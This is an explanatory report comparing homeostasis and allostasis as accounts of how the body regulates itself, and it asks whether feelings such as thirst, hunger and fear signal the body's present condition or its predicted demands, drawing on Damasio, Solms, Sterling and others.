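# Allostasis and homeostasis as rival accounts of what feelings signal

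## What homeostasis, allostasis and feeling mean

Homeostasis and allostasis are two accounts of how a living body regulates itself, keeping quantities such as its temperature, the sugar in its blood and the water in its tissues at levels at which its organs can work. The American physiologist Walter Cannon introduced the term homeostasis in 1926. In its classical form, homeostasis explains regulation as the correction of departures from a preferred state. The biologists Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer coined the term allostasis in 1988 to explain regulation as preparation for demands that the brain expects. Both ideas began in physiology and medicine, but they matter for psychology too, because hunger, fatigue, pain and unease all seem to be related to the state of the body, and the two accounts suggest different views of that relationship.

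A person who comes in thirsty from an afternoon of gardening has less water in her blood because she has sweated, and her thirst seems to signal that lack. Claude Bernard, the nineteenth-century French physiologist on whose work Cannon built, saw thirst in roughly this way, counting it among the mechanisms that replenish water when it runs low (Bechtel and Bich, 2024, *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon*). On another day she might feel thirsty as she sits down to dinner, although her blood holds as much water as usual. Eating will soon raise the concentration of dissolved substances in her blood, one of the disturbances that a meal causes (Ramsay and Woods, 2014, *Clarifying the Roles of Homeostasis and Allostasis in Physiological Regulation*). Her thirst at the table could therefore signal a shortage that has not yet arrived. So could her thirst after gardening, since she would have gone on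 losing water if she had done nothing. Nobody can tell from the thirst alone whether it signals a lack that exists or one that is coming.

### A heated room

The vocabulary of regulation comes largely from engineering, and a heated room can illustrate it. The air temperature is the regulated variable, the quantity that the system keeps within bounds. The value on the thermostat's dial, say 20 °C, is the set point. A thermometer is the sensor, and the heater is the effector, the part that can change the regulated variable. When the thermometer reads less than 20 °C, the difference is the error, and the heater works to reduce it. Negative feedback is control that measures an error after it has arisen and acts to reduce it. Bechtel and Bich trace the idea to a water clock that Ktesibios built in Alexandria in the second century BCE, in which a float opened a valve whenever the water fell below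 its target level.

In 1965 the physiologist H. T. Hammel wrote the scheme down for body heat:

R − R₀ = α(T_h − T_set)

R is the rate at which the body produces heat, R₀ is its basal rate, T_h is the temperature the body measures, and T_set is the set point. The constant α determines how strongly heat production responds to the difference between T_h and T_set. It must be negative so that a fall in temperature raises heat production.

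A made-up room shows the effect of a rule of this kind. The room loses 100 watts for every degree it is warmer than the air outside, and its heater gives out 900 watts for every degree the room is below 20 °C. When it is 10 °C outside, heat gain and loss balance with the room at 19 °C. When it is 0 °C outside, they balance at 18 °C. The heater never gets the room to the set point because it runs only while there is an error, and a colder night requires a larger error.

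Delay makes this worse. Suppose the heater's output lags an hour behind the thermometer, the room loses a kilowatt-hour of heat for each degree it cools, and the outside temperature drops suddenly from 10 °C to 0 °C. The room cools by nearly a degree before the heater responds, and it sinks to about 17.6 °C before settling at 18 °C. A stronger response of 1,800 watts per degree would cut the lasting shortfall from two degrees to about one. But with an hour's lag, the extra heat would keep arriving after the room had warmed and still be missing after it had cooled, so the temperature would swing up and down without settling. Engineers call this ringing, and Sterling names it as one of the marks of poor control in his chapter of *Allostasis, Homeostasis, and the Costs of Physiological Adaptation*, edited by Schulkin (2004).

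A heater can also follow the weather forecast instead of a thermostat. Someone who knows how fast the room loses heat can calculate that it needs 2,000 watts to stay at 20 °C when it is 0 °C outside, and can program the heater to start an hour before the cold arrives. This is anticipatory control, which engineers call feedforward, and it acts on a forecast before an error arises. But it depends on a good forecast and a correct figure for the room's heat loss, and it cannot detect a mistake in either. If the night stays at 10 °C and the heater still delivers 2,000 watts, the room drifts up towards 30 °C. A sensible design keeps the thermostat as well, to correct errors the forecast misses.

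Bodies use both feedback and anticipation. When oxygen in the blood falls below a threshold, sensors in the carotid body, a small organ in the neck, trigger faster breathing, which is feedback. Cold can trigger an anticipatory response. Ramsay and Woods describe how temperature sensors in the skin respond to a cold environment before the body's core temperature has changed, and how their signals narrow the blood vessels near the surface and raise heat production. Some responses have to start early because they are slow. Bechtel and Bich report the circadian biologist Martin Moore-Ede's argument that a response which requires cells to build particular proteins will come too late unless it begins before the change that calls for it. Delay matters less for other variables. Mohiyeddini and Kamel-ElSayed (2026), in *Integrating reflex, feedback, and prediction*, point out that core temperature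 can drift by several degrees before cells suffer damage, which gives feedback time to work.

These terms apply less neatly to a body than to a room. Ramsay and Woods treat eating as an effector that probably helps to regulate body fat or something close to it, although people tend to speak as if eating itself were regulated. One effector can also help or disturb several variables at once. For example, an animal that is both overheated and short of water may sweat less, which protects the concentration of its blood but lets its temperature rise. "Set point" fits least well, because nobody has found anything in the body like a thermostat's dial. Ramsay and Woods treat the term as a metaphor. Physiologists observe which level an animal defends, through responses such as shivering or moving to a warmer spot, and describe that level as if it were a target.

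### Two models of regulation and one false friend

Homeostasis is regulation that keeps a bodily variable within a viable range, classically by correcting departures from it. Cannon used the word for the stability of the organism and, in a fuller definition of 1929, for the steady states that its coordinated reactions maintain. He illustrated it with blood sugar, which by his figures ordinarily varies between 70 and 130 milligrams per decilitre. Below 70 the body releases more sugar from its stores, at around 45 serious symptoms appear, and above 180 the body loses sugar through the kidneys. Cannon gave a range here, not a single target, and whether homeostasis ever required a fixed set point is still disputed.

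Allostasis is regulation that changes bodily variables in advance to meet predicted demand. In a passage that Bechtel and Bich quote, Sterling and Eyer's *Allostasis* (1988) defined the word as "stability through change", meaning that an organism stays stable by varying its internal conditions to match what its surroundings require. Sterling's *Predictive regulation and human design* uses "predictive regulation" as a plain-language equivalent.

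Sterling recalls in the Schulkin volume that he and Eyer chose a new word to stress that "parameters vary, and variation anticipates demand". The heater that follows the forecast illustrates only the second claim, since it acts early to hold the same 20 °C. A host who expects thirty guests to dance in the room, and turns the heating down to 16 °C an hour before they come, both acts early and changes the target. A body could do either of these without the other. Fever, for instance, raises the temperature that the body defends, whether or not one regards the rise as a response to a forecast.

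Allostatic load is distinct from allostasis, though the two terms often appear together. McEwen and Stellar (1993), in *Stress and the individual*, defined allostatic load as the harm to the body from long exposure to heightened or fluctuating nervous and hormonal responses, in someone who repeatedly faces challenges they find stressful. For example, blood pressure begins to rise before a person wakes, which prepares the body for standing up and moving about. This rise is allostasis, and it happens every morning in healthy people. Blood pressure that stays high through years of strain damages the arteries, and that damage is part of allostatic load.

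Allostasis and allostatic load are easy to confuse because later writers changed the meaning of allostasis. Ramsay and Woods note that Sterling and Eyer used the word for efficient regulation that places minimal burden on the body. Others came to use it for regulation that keeps a variable steady at the price of a considerable burden, so many now associate allostasis itself with disease. Ramsay and Woods also cite the physiologist Trevor Day, who asked why we don't speak of homeostatic load, since correcting errors burdens the body too. The question is fair, because evidence of wear shows that regulation has been working hard for a long time, but not whether it relied on forecasts or errors.

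### Feelings, and the bodily changes that go with them

In this report, a feeling is a conscious state with some pleasant or unpleasant quality, such as thirst, fatigue or calm. Its valence is how pleasant or unpleasant it is, and its arousal is how activated or quiet the person feels. The two vary separately. Terror and dejection are both unpleasant, but terror is high in arousal and dejection is low. Elation and contentment, which are both pleasant, differ in the same way. Physiologists also use "arousal" for activation of the body, such as a racing heart or a surge of stress hormones, which is its meaning in the subtitle of Sterling and Eyer's chapter, *A New Paradigm to Explain Arousal Pathology*.

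Interoception is the brain's sensing and modelling of the state of the body. Some of its signals travel through the vagus nerve from the internal organs to the brainstem, and then on to the insula, a region of cortex folded deep inside the brain. Modelling is needed because the signals the brain receives are partial, and it has to combine them with what it has learned to estimate the body's state. Interoception is broader than feeling, because the brain also tracks things that hardly anyone feels, such as blood pressure from one heartbeat to the next.

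A bodily change and the feeling that may accompany it are therefore different things, and either can occur without the other in its usual form. When a hand touches a hot surface, the arm pulls it back before the person feels pain. Mohiyeddini and Kamel-ElSayed give the response time of such spinal reflexes as 20 to 50 milliseconds. Since the pain comes after this movement, its function cannot be to start the movement.

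Fever shows that a feeling of cold cannot be a simple reading of body temperature. Early in an infection, chemical signals from the immune system raise the temperature that the body defends, from 37 °C to perhaps 39 °C. A patient at 37 °C then shivers and feels cold, although the same temperature felt neutral the day before. The feeling must depend at least partly on the temperature the body is currently defending. We can describe the chill as a signal of a present shortfall from the new level or as part of the body's preparation to fight the infection, and these facts alone fit both descriptions.

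### Three questions and three positions

People arguing about allostasis and feeling can confuse three questions: how the body regulates itself, what feelings signal about that regulation, and why those signals are felt at all, when the same information could guide the body without being felt.

Knowing how the brain regulates the body does not tell us what feelings report. Even if Sterling is right that the brain regulates mostly by prediction, thirst might track only the water that the blood lacks now, while kidneys, hormones and habit do the forecasting outside awareness. And even if most regulation is feedback, feelings might be an exception, a late and energy-intensive faculty that evolved for looking ahead. A feeling reports a condition, in the sense meant here, if its presence and strength vary with that condition dependably enough for the person to act on it. A thermometer reports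 the temperature in the same sense, and the person need not know what the feeling is about. Experiments could then test, at least in principle, whether feelings follow the body's present state or the coming demand, using cases in which the two would lead to different feelings. Ordinary thirst after gardening is a poor test because both would lead to thirst.

Neither homeostasis nor allostasis answers the harder question of why the report is felt. The thermostat carries information about the room's current temperature, and the heater that follows the forecast carries information about the coming night, but few people would suppose that either feels chilly. Something more has to explain why thirst is unpleasant to someone, and theories of consciousness disagree about what that is. The dispute between homeostasis and allostasis concerns the other two questions.

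The present-condition view is that feelings signal how the body is doing now, relative to a viable range. The expected-demand view is that feelings signal how well the body is placed to meet the demands the brain predicts. The same-model view is that allostasis is homeostasis properly understood, and that anticipation was always part of keeping the body viable or fits easily into that idea. The same-model view is about regulation, while the other two are rival views about feelings, so someone who holds the same-model view still has to explain what the thirst at the dinner table signalled.

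## The view that feelings report the body's present condition

The view that feelings report the body's present condition is easiest to defend for thirst that occurs when the blood has lost water. Antonio Damasio, a neuroscientist at the University of Southern California, has built a theory of feeling on such cases since the 1990s. Damasio and Carvalho (2013), in *The nature of feelings*, define feelings as "mental experiences of body states". Singer and Damasio (2025), in *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness*, state more explicitly that homeostatic feelings, such as hunger, thirst and wellbeing, "describe the current internal state of the organism" and arise when the body departs significantly from physiological balance.

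On this view, feelings can still help people prepare for the future. A driver whose fuel gauge reads a quarter full can work out that she won't reach the next city, but the gauge measures only the fuel in the tank. At its strongest, the view holds that a feeling likewise depends only on the body's present state, and that people use memory and reasoning to forecast. The fact that hungry people plan meals is therefore consistent with the view. Evidence against it would be a feeling that changes with the forecast while the body stays the same.

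### From a departure to a feeling

Damasio and Carvalho start from the range of bodily conditions that favours survival and optimal function, so their theory doesn't need a single target like a thermostat's. Signals about the body's state reach the brain through the vagus nerve and through a pathway that starts in lamina I, a thin layer of the spinal cord. Fibres of the lamina I pathway respond to temperature, tissue injury, blood flow, acidity, oxygen and carbon dioxide. The brain can also sample the blood directly, through a few small regions that lack the usual barrier between blood and brain.

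Signals about the body's condition converge on clusters of neurons in the upper brainstem, which form maps of the body. Activity in a map corresponds to the size and location of a disturbance, and it triggers what Damasio and Carvalho call an action programme, an innate set of responses. In hunger, these include stomach movements, salivation and a search for food. Eating changes the map again, which ends the programme. So far the account describes negative feedback, which does not require feeling. The body adjusts heart rate, hormones and immunity in much the same way without conscious experience.

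A feeling occurs when the person consciously experiences the mapped state, which by then includes the effects of the action programme. Concentrated blood leads to a dry mouth and makes the kidneys retain water, and thirst is the experience of a body in that condition. The sight of a bear speeds up the heart and releases adrenaline, and the feeling of fear is the experience of those changes. Damasio and Carvalho can therefore hold that the feeling of fear is about the body's present condition, even though a threat of harm in the near future causes it.

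On this account, bodily states are good or bad for survival, and a feeling's valence reflects the direction and size of the body's departure from its homeostatic range. Damasio and Carvalho are more tentative about why some departures become conscious. They suggest that a slight disturbance activates few nerve fibres, a moderate one activates enough to trigger automatic correction, and a major one activates so many that the person also feels it and can choose what to do. This is a model, and they report no experiment that shows such a threshold.

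The structure of the nerves lends this view some support. Many interoceptive fibres lack myelin, the fatty sheath that speeds up conduction, and lamina I fibres carry signals at only 1 to 8 metres per second, compared with 14 to 60 for the fibres that serve the outward senses. Damasio and Carvalho suggest that a sheath would stop chemicals in the surrounding fluid from reaching receptors along the fibre. Singer and Damasio build on this to argue that interoception follows the body continuously and in real time. Such a fibre can respond only to chemicals that are already there, so its signal reflects the body's present condition. But the brain may combine that signal with much other information before a feeling arises.

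### Pain, itch and temperature

The neuroanatomist A. D. Craig reached a similar position based on the wiring of the spinal cord. He grouped pain and temperature with hunger and thirst, because the lamina I pathway carries signals about pain and temperature alongside signals about the chemistry and blood supply of the tissues. Researchers had often grouped pain and temperature with touch, as senses directed at the outside world. The title of Craig's 2002 paper, which Damasio and Carvalho cite, calls interoception "the sense of the physiological condition of the body", and the title of a 2003 paper describes pain as a "homeostatic emotion".

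Craig used the term "homeostatic emotion" for a sensation joined to a motive. Thirst combines a dry discomfort with an urge to drink, itch combines a sensation in the skin with an urge to scratch, and pain combines a sensation with an urge to protect the injured part. Temperature is the most persuasive example. The same cool room is pleasant to someone who has just run for a bus and unpleasant to someone who has been sitting still all morning, so the feeling must depend on the body's needs as well as the air.

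Craig later argued that human feelings depend on the insula. Damasio and Carvalho reject this, partly because one patient still felt pain, hunger and thirst after a brain infection had destroyed the insula on both sides. Craig, Damasio and Carvalho disagree about where in the brain feelings arise, but they agree that feelings represent the condition of the body.

Damasio's recent papers give bodily feelings an even larger role. In *Sensing, feeling and consciousness* (2024), Damasio and Damasio treat them as the first events of consciousness. In *Homeostatic Feelings and the Emergence of Consciousness* (2024), they hypothesize that consciousness in mammals combines a continuous supply of such feelings with sensory images that have a point of view.

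In the 2013 account, wellbeing signaled optimal function, which seems to mean a body comfortably within its viable range. Singer and Damasio instead list wellbeing and satiety among "positive" deviations from physiological balance. It's hard to see how a deviation could be good if balance is the best condition. But if some other condition is better, then feelings signal more than where the body stands relative to the limits of its viable range.

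### Which needs an animal feels

Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist at the University of Cape Town, accepts much of Damasio's theory and asks which departures from homeostasis an animal feels, since it can't feel them all at once. In *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* (2019), he proposes that moving away from a homeostatic settling point, the value around which a variable normally comes to rest, feels unpleasant and that moving back feels pleasant. On this account, valence depends on the direction of change, so a runner whose temperature has peaked at 39 °C and begun to fall should already feel some pleasure, even though she is still too hot.

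In *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026) argue that an animal can't just add up its departures from its many settling points. They imagine an animal in a burning building whose overheating and suffocation each stand at 8 out of 10, for a total of 16 out of 20. If the animal escaped the flames and its overheating dropped to 1, the total would fall to 9, but the animal would still suffocate. Each need therefore has to remain a separate category with its own limits. Solms thinks these categories are probably the origin of the different qualities of feeling. On this view, air hunger feels unlike heat because no amount of cooling makes up for a lack of air.

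The animal still needs a common measure to choose between actions. Solms and colleagues use expected free energy, which in active inference scores a course of action by how uncertain its results are and how far they are likely to fall from the outcomes the agent prefers. They calculate it from a model that keeps the needs separate, so priorities can shift with circumstances. Because an animal can't eat and sleep at the same time, one need has to wait. Hunger may outweigh fatigue up to a point, after which fatigue takes priority.

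Solms and colleagues use the bladder to illustrate the competition. It fills throughout a long lecture, but the listener feels the need to urinate only at the end, when she can do something about it. If the need becomes acute, she feels it during the lecture.

They claim that, in general, an animal feels a need when it is uncertain of meeting that need and has to act voluntarily. They describe reflexes and instincts as predictions inherited through natural selection, such as the prediction that panting will cool a hot animal. While these predictions hold, the body can regulate itself without feeling, as it ordinarily does with blood pressure. Breathing is usually automatic too, but in a burning building the reflex fails because the air contains too much carbon dioxide and too little oxygen, and the animal feels air hunger. This feeling worsens or eases as the animal tries different ways out,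 which guides its choices before it is too late. Once an animal has learned a reliable solution, the solution tends to become automatic and the feeling fades.

Solms also gives the idea a simplified mathematical form, which he developed with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Here e is the prediction error, the sensed value minus the predicted one, and ω is precision, the confidence that the system places in a signal. Free energy is

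F = ½(e·ω·e − log ω)

For a single variable, the confidence ω changes at the rate ½(1/ω − e²), so for a constant error e it settles at 1/e². An error of 0.5 gives a confidence of 4, and an error of 2 gives 0.25. This confidence determines how strongly errors influence action and perception, and Solms identifies feeling with its adjustment. For needs such as thirst, an animal inherits its predictions, so it can't cure thirst by learning to expect concentrated blood. The equations describe a process that could run without experience. Solms concedes that unfelt states could conceivably do the same work, but argues that vertebrates happen to do it by feeling.

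Uncertainty and need don't always go together. Someone holding her breath knows that she can breathe whenever she likes, but her air hunger still grows as carbon dioxide builds up in her blood. Solms might answer that she has suspended a reflex and made breathing a voluntary matter. But then the demand for voluntary action explains the feeling, and uncertainty adds little to the explanation. Her case suits Damasio's simpler account better, because the feeling grows with a present change in her blood even though she is certain of relief.

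### What the view explains

The present-condition view explains why there are different kinds of feelings and why thirst eases after drinking. Different deficits need different remedies, and an animal that felt only general distress could not tell whether to drink or run. Thirst eases because the brain monitors the disturbance that triggered it and ends the response when the disturbance is gone.

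The view also explains why feelings motivate. Solms and colleagues illustrate this with John Locke's puzzle about colour, in which two people whose experiences of red and green were swapped might behave identically all their lives. But someone whose pleasure and pain were swapped would seek out injury, avoid food and not live long.

The expected-demand view could also explain some of this. A forecast of dehydration differs in kind from a forecast of overheating, and either would be a reason to act. The easing of feelings after repair is more useful evidence, if the repair comes first.

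### Feelings that arrive early and ease early

A thirsty person who drinks a large glass of water usually feels relief within a minute or two, but the water needs ten minutes or more to restore her blood to normal. Recordings in mice have found thirst and hunger neurons that respond just as early. A cold cloth on the back of the neck likewise feels good at once, long before it could cool the body's core. Feelings can also arrive before the body lacks anything. A diner may feel thirsty as she sits down to eat, and someone who always has lunch at one o'clock may grow hungry at a quarter to, even after a large breakfast.

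A defender of the view can reply that the blood is only part of the body. Drinking also wets the mouth and stretches the stomach, and the interoceptive system monitors both, so thirst might report the present state of mouth, stomach and blood together. This reply is reasonable, but it changes the view by making thirst depend on a forecast. A wet mouth matters to survival mainly because water in the mouth usually reaches the blood. That forecast, whether learned or evolved, can be wrong. Seawater wets the mouth just as well but leaves the blood more concentrated.

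Damasio and Carvalho can also reply that people feel the effects of the body's own preparations. If the stomach contracts and the mouth waters as one o'clock approaches, hunger can report those present changes. They explain fear in the same way. This reply has difficulty explaining valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is. A heart rate of 130 goes with terror in front of a bear and may go with delight at the top of a ski slope. Neither person's heart needs to slow down, because both people are about to use the extra blood flow. If valence depended only on how far the heart rate was from its usual range, the two experiences should be equally unpleasant. Other bodily changes, perhaps in hormones or the distribution of blood, might explain the difference, and reasoning alone can't rule that out. But the most obvious difference between the two people is what they expect to happen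 next.

A full bladder poses a similar problem for Solms. It holds almost the same volume just before a lecture ends as just after, yet the listener feels the need to urinate only after. Solms can say that the opportunity to urinate determines which need she feels, while the feeling still concerns a present need. This is coherent, but the opportunity is a fact about what she could do in the next few minutes. The example comes from everyday life, not an experiment, and the lecture may have distracted her.

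### How much of the future the theory already contains

Damasio has never limited feelings to correcting errors. In 2013 Damasio and Carvalho wrote that feelings make it easier to learn what causes imbalances and to anticipate "future adverse or favourable conditions". This is compatible with the view that feelings report the body's present condition, since a driver can also learn from a fuel gauge and plan around its reading.

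Some later papers by Damasio and Damasio also connect feelings to the future. *Sensing, feeling and consciousness* says that feelings inform us whether we are "faring well or not so well" and suggest what we might do next to "fare even better". It adds that feelings reflect whether an organism is pursuing life efficiently or inefficiently, "with the risk of disease". A feeling that varied with the risk of disease would depend on a prognosis. *Consciousness begins with feeling, not thinking* lists "the tingling anticipation of a pleasure soon to come" among the things readers might be feeling. But the mechanism in these papers is still a continuous mapping of the body as it is, with no account of how the brain would estimate a risk or a coming pleasure.

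Solms and colleagues describe affect as resting on an extended form of "homeostasis (and allostasis)". The simulated agent they are developing ranks its needs by considering likely future needs and opportunities as well as present ones. They add that such an agent should feel good when it can take an action that it infers will bring it closer to its preferred state. A thirsty person could then feel better at the first swallow, or on seeing a tap. This explains early relief more easily than Damasio's account does, but only because pleasure and displeasure now depend on the animal's predicted prospects of correcting its present condition, which Solms still treats as what it needs to put right.

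Seth and Friston (2016), in *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain*, bring homeostasis and allostasis closer together in their account of how the brain regulates the body. They propose that the brain's predictions about the body act as set points for its reflexes. Before a sprint, the brain might predict a heart rate of 120 while the heart is beating at 70. The error is 50 beats per minute, and the reflexes raise the heart rate to remove it. This corrects a present departure from the set point and also prepares the body for the sprint. Seth and Friston acknowledge that the scheme lacked direct evidence when they wrote. Solms holds that a person feels the error that remains after the brain has done its best to predict, whereas Seth and Friston think predictions are the more likely vehicle of conscious emotional experience.

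If set points can be predictions, then correcting departures from them and preparing for demands are mostly the same kind of regulation. The two views still have a narrower disagreement about feelings. Damasio and Carvalho's account implies that a new forecast can change a feeling only by first changing the body, for instance by speeding up the heart or drying the mouth. On the expected-demand view, the forecast alone could change the feeling. Early relief from thirst shows that thirst doesn't follow the blood alone, but it doesn't settle this disagreement, because drinking changes the mouth and stomach as well as the forecast.

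Damasio's older work makes the disagreement harder to test. Solms recalls that in 1994 Damasio also allowed for "as if" states, in which the brain maps a bodily change that hasn't happened. If such states are common, feelings could follow forecasts while the body stays the same, and the present-condition view would lose the claim that distinguishes it from its rival. If they are rare, an experiment could in principle decide between the two views by changing what people expect without changing their mouth, stomach or blood.

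## Sterling's case that the brain regulates by prediction

Changing only what people expect would be a good test of what feelings signal, but the test matters most if the brain forecasts the body's needs. Sterling, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the brain does this constantly and that correcting errors is secondary. He argues from the efficiency of living things and supports the argument with measurements of blood pressure, blood flow and insulin.

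### Stroke in Cleveland

In the mid-1960s Sterling canvassed door to door in Central and Hough, two segregated Black neighbourhoods of Cleveland. Many people who answered the door had had a stroke, which left them with a face that sagged on one side or a limp and a crutch. He recalls in the Schulkin volume that stroke was rare in his own community, and that he saw none when he later canvassed in Brookline, a wealthy white town in Massachusetts. Around 1970 he met Joseph Eyer, who had gathered epidemiological evidence that stroke, heart disease and hypertension (persistently high blood pressure) accompany migration, unemployment, segregation and divorce.

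The two men then looked for a way that a person's circumstances could affect her arteries. Microscopists had recently found nerve fibres on all blood vessels, on the kidney cells that release renin (a hormone involved in raising blood pressure), and on the pancreas cells that release insulin. John Mason had measured hormones in awake monkeys and found that even a mild demand for attention raised the hormones that break down the body's stores and lowered those that build them up. When the demand was prolonged, the monkeys' blood pressure stayed high.

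The example that most impressed Sterling and Eyer came from the Philadelphia Child Guidance Clinic. One diabetic child had needed emergency hospital treatment 23 times in two years for ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, and a drug that blocks some effects of adrenaline hadn't helped. The relapses stopped after therapists encouraged the parents to express their disagreements directly instead of through the child. In another family, the clinic took blood samples while the parents argued in front of their two diabetic children. Both parents tried to win over one child, Dede, and the fatty acids in her blood rose far above those of the other, Violet, who stayed out of the quarrel.

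These cases come from only two families, with no comparison group. They suggest that a family quarrel can change a child's blood chemistry through the brain, and that treating the chemistry alone may fail. They don't show that the brain predicts, because Dede's brain could have reacted only after the quarrel began. Sterling and Eyer named their model in 1988, partly because they thought a name would give the idea a better chance. Their claim about anticipation therefore still needed its own evidence.

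### The argument from efficiency

Sterling argues that natural selection favors organisms that use energy and materials efficiently. In his account, efficiency requires organs to share resources, sharing requires central control, and central control works best when it acts on forecasts.

Sterling reasons from competition among animals. An animal that could withstand every conceivable load would be slow and need more food than its rivals, while one that collapsed under a common load would die. He therefore expects each organ to cope with the loads it is likely to meet plus a modest margin, much as an engineer chooses the strength of a lift cable. He also expects the organs' capacities to match, since a gut that absorbed more fuel than the muscles could ever burn would be wasteful. He and the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin later applied the same reasoning to nerve cells in their book *Principles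 of Neural Design* (2015).

Organs share blood during exercise because the muscles' supply rises by more than the heart's output. At rest, the skeletal muscles receive about 1.2 litres of blood a minute, roughly 20 per cent of the heart's output, which implies a total of about 6 litres. At peak effort they receive about 22 litres, roughly 90 per cent of the output, which implies a total of about 24. The muscles therefore gain nearly 21 litres a minute, while the heart adds only about 18. The other 2 litres or so must come from other organs, which agrees with Sterling's statement that muscle borrows about 10 per cent of its peak flow. Most of it comes from the kidneys and the digestive organs. These two groups each receive about 20 per cent of the blood at rest and about 1 per cent at peak effort, so the supply to each falls from roughly 1.2 litres a minute to a quarter of a litre.

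Muscles could avoid borrowing only if they had a reserve of their own. But tissues can store very little oxygen, so the reserve would have to be extra blood, with extra heart and lung capacity to pump and oxygenate it and extra digestive capacity to feed it. The animal would carry all this every day but rarely use it.

Lending between organs creates conflicts. A woman who runs for a train on a hot day after a large lunch needs more blood in her legs to move, in her gut to absorb the meal and in her skin to cool down. Local mechanisms in each organ respond only to that organ's needs, so something else has to compare the needs and enforce a priority. Sterling thinks only the brain can do this. In extreme cases it may make her vomit or faint, with the accompanying nausea or dizziness. The brain takes 20 per cent of a 70-kilogram man's resting blood flow, though it makes up only 2 per cent of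 his weight, but it can't lend much because a few seconds without blood cause unconsciousness.

The step from central control to forecasting is the hardest to establish, because a controller that only compared present shortages could also move blood between organs. In 2012 Sterling argued that feedback is "inherently inefficient" and listed four advantages of anticipating needs. Errors become smaller and rarer, organs match their capacities so that none limits the others, systems share reserves, and the brain learns from its errors to prevent later ones. Matched capacities and shared reserves seem to come from coordination, whether or not the coordinator predicts needs. The advantage specific to forecasting is that it prevents errors, which depends on how accurate the forecasts are.

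Regulating by prediction also uses energy, and can waste it. Cannon reported in 1920 that members of the Harvard football team, anticipating a game, had so much glucose in their blood that it spilled into their urine. Sterling cites this as an example of the brain preparing the body for hard work. He is probably right, but the players could no longer burn the glucose they had lost. Nerve signals also take a lot of energy. By the figures Sterling gave in 2018, the sodium current through a single membrane channel for one millisecond takes about 2,000 times as much energy as the last step of a hormone's signal. He infers that brains evolved to send electrical signals sparingly.

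Efficiency is therefore a reason to expect prediction where needs are regular, responses are slow and errors are harmful. The body's daily clock fits all three conditions, and Sterling treats it as the earliest form of predictive regulation. The clock switches metabolism between foraging and repair, and it governs clocks in other tissues that prepare the liver before meals and muscle before exercise. Where needs are irregular and responses are quick, feedback may be more efficient, and efficiency alone can't establish which kind of regulation is more common.

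### Six principles

In the Schulkin volume, Sterling set out six principles of allostasis. Three restate the argument that organisms are efficient, and that efficiency requires organs to trade resources and the brain to predict what they will need. The other three are that sensors adapt their sensitivity to the expected range of inputs, that effectors adapt their output to the expected range of demand, and that regulation depends on behaviour, whose neural mechanisms also adapt.

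Vision shows why sensors need to adapt. Light varies 10-billion-fold between day and night, but a visual sensor responds in proportion to light over only about a tenfold range. If that range were fixed, the sensor would be useless for most of the day, so it shifts its most sensitive range to the light levels that are now likely. This is a forecast in a weak sense, since the shift helps only if the next few minutes resemble the last few.

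Adaptation can also make a bad prediction harder to correct. When people eat far more than they need, Sterling argues, the brain keeps predicting a need for more insulin. Tissues adapt by responding less to insulin, so the body needs even more of it, which can lead to type 2 diabetes. Behaviour can also help or hinder regulation. An animal saves energy by moving to a warm place before it cools, but some hormones that raise blood pressure also increase the appetite for salt, which helps keep the pressure high.

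### One person's blood pressure over a day

Sterling's best-known evidence, published by Bevan and colleagues in 1969, is a record of one healthy adult's blood pressure at five-minute intervals over 24 hours. In each pair of numbers below, the higher is the pressure as the heart contracts and the lower is the pressure between beats.

| Situation | Pressure (mm Hg) |
|---|---|
| Most frequent daytime level | about 110/70 |
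| Dozing in a lecture | 80/50 |
| After a prankster jabbed him with a pin | 150/70 |
| Sex | 170/90 |
| Sleep | about 70/40 |
| Lowest hour of sleep | 55/30 |

In the morning the pressure rose nearly to its level during sex and stayed high for hours.

Sterling sees no sign in this record that the body defends a blood pressure of 110/70. If it did, he argues, the pressure should stay close to that level except when something arousing raised it. Instead, it spends about as much time far below that level as above it. Poor control would make the pressure lag or oscillate, like the temperature in the badly heated room, but he finds that the changes closely match the man's activities. He concludes that 110/70 is common because it suits the most common demand, that of an ordinary waking hour.

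Suppose a woman needs a systolic blood pressure of 70 during eight hours of sleep, 110 during fourteen hours of ordinary activity and 150 during two hours of exertion, and her body meets each need. Her average is 100, but holding her pressure there all day would give her the wrong pressure at every hour. Her most common reading is 110 because ordinary activity fills most of her day. A doctor who took either number as her body's target would be mistaken, because each only summarizes her day.

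The example shows that an average need not be a target, but the real record is weaker evidence for prediction. It comes from one person, and nobody measured how much oxygen his tissues needed, so Sterling infers the demand from what the man was doing. The man can't have predicted the pin, so the jump to 150/70 was a reaction to the jab, even if it prepared him for whatever might come next. Readings five minutes apart also can't show whether the pressure changed a few seconds before or after a demand.

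Exercise provides better evidence about timing. According to *Neural set point for the control of arterial pressure*, blood pressure rises by about 15 to 20 per cent as soon as exercise begins, and sometimes before. Blood flow to the muscles increases, and so does the activity of the nerves that supply the blood vessels of other organs, such as the kidneys. This is the borrowing pattern Sterling describes. A rise that comes before the first movement can't be a response to a shortage caused by the exercise.

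### Could the target be moving?

A defender of set points can accept every reading in the record and say that the target moved. Suppose the body changes its pressure P at a rate proportional to the gap between P and a target S:

dP/dt = k(S − P)

Here k measures how strongly the body responds. Rearranging the equation gives the target that would explain any change:

S = P + (1/k)(dP/dt)

If the pressure falls steadily from 110 to 80 over ten minutes, and k is 0.5 per minute, the target must have been 6 mm Hg below the pressure throughout the fall. The same calculation gives a moving target for any smooth fluctuating record and any value of k. So a fluctuating record can rule out tight control around a fixed target, but not a moving target.

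Sterling knew of this reply, which the biologist Nicholas Mrosovsky had developed in 1990 under the name rheostasis. He grants that shifting set points "might seem to describe certain cases", such as fever, but answers that even in fever the temperature responds to specific signals that vary in useful ways. He thinks the goal of all this variation is to perform well with the least waste, rather than to stay constant. His objection concerns what the set-point model explains, and it leaves open whether a moving target could describe the data. A target that moves with every change of activity adds little unless we know what moves it, and Sterling thinks the brain's forecast of demand does. His diagram of allostasis keeps a set point and a feedback loop, and adds prediction and prior knowledge.

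Other writers disagree about what to do with the set point. *Self-Organization of Blood Pressure Regulation* describes a conundrum in which homeostasis needs a fixed reference value but must also keep retuning it, and proposes doing without set points. *Stratodynamics* instead reads allostasis as regulation towards a target that the organism creates by anticipating demand. According to *A Copernican Approach to Brain Advancement*, Sterling's critics have mostly replied that Bernard and Cannon never thought the body was constant.

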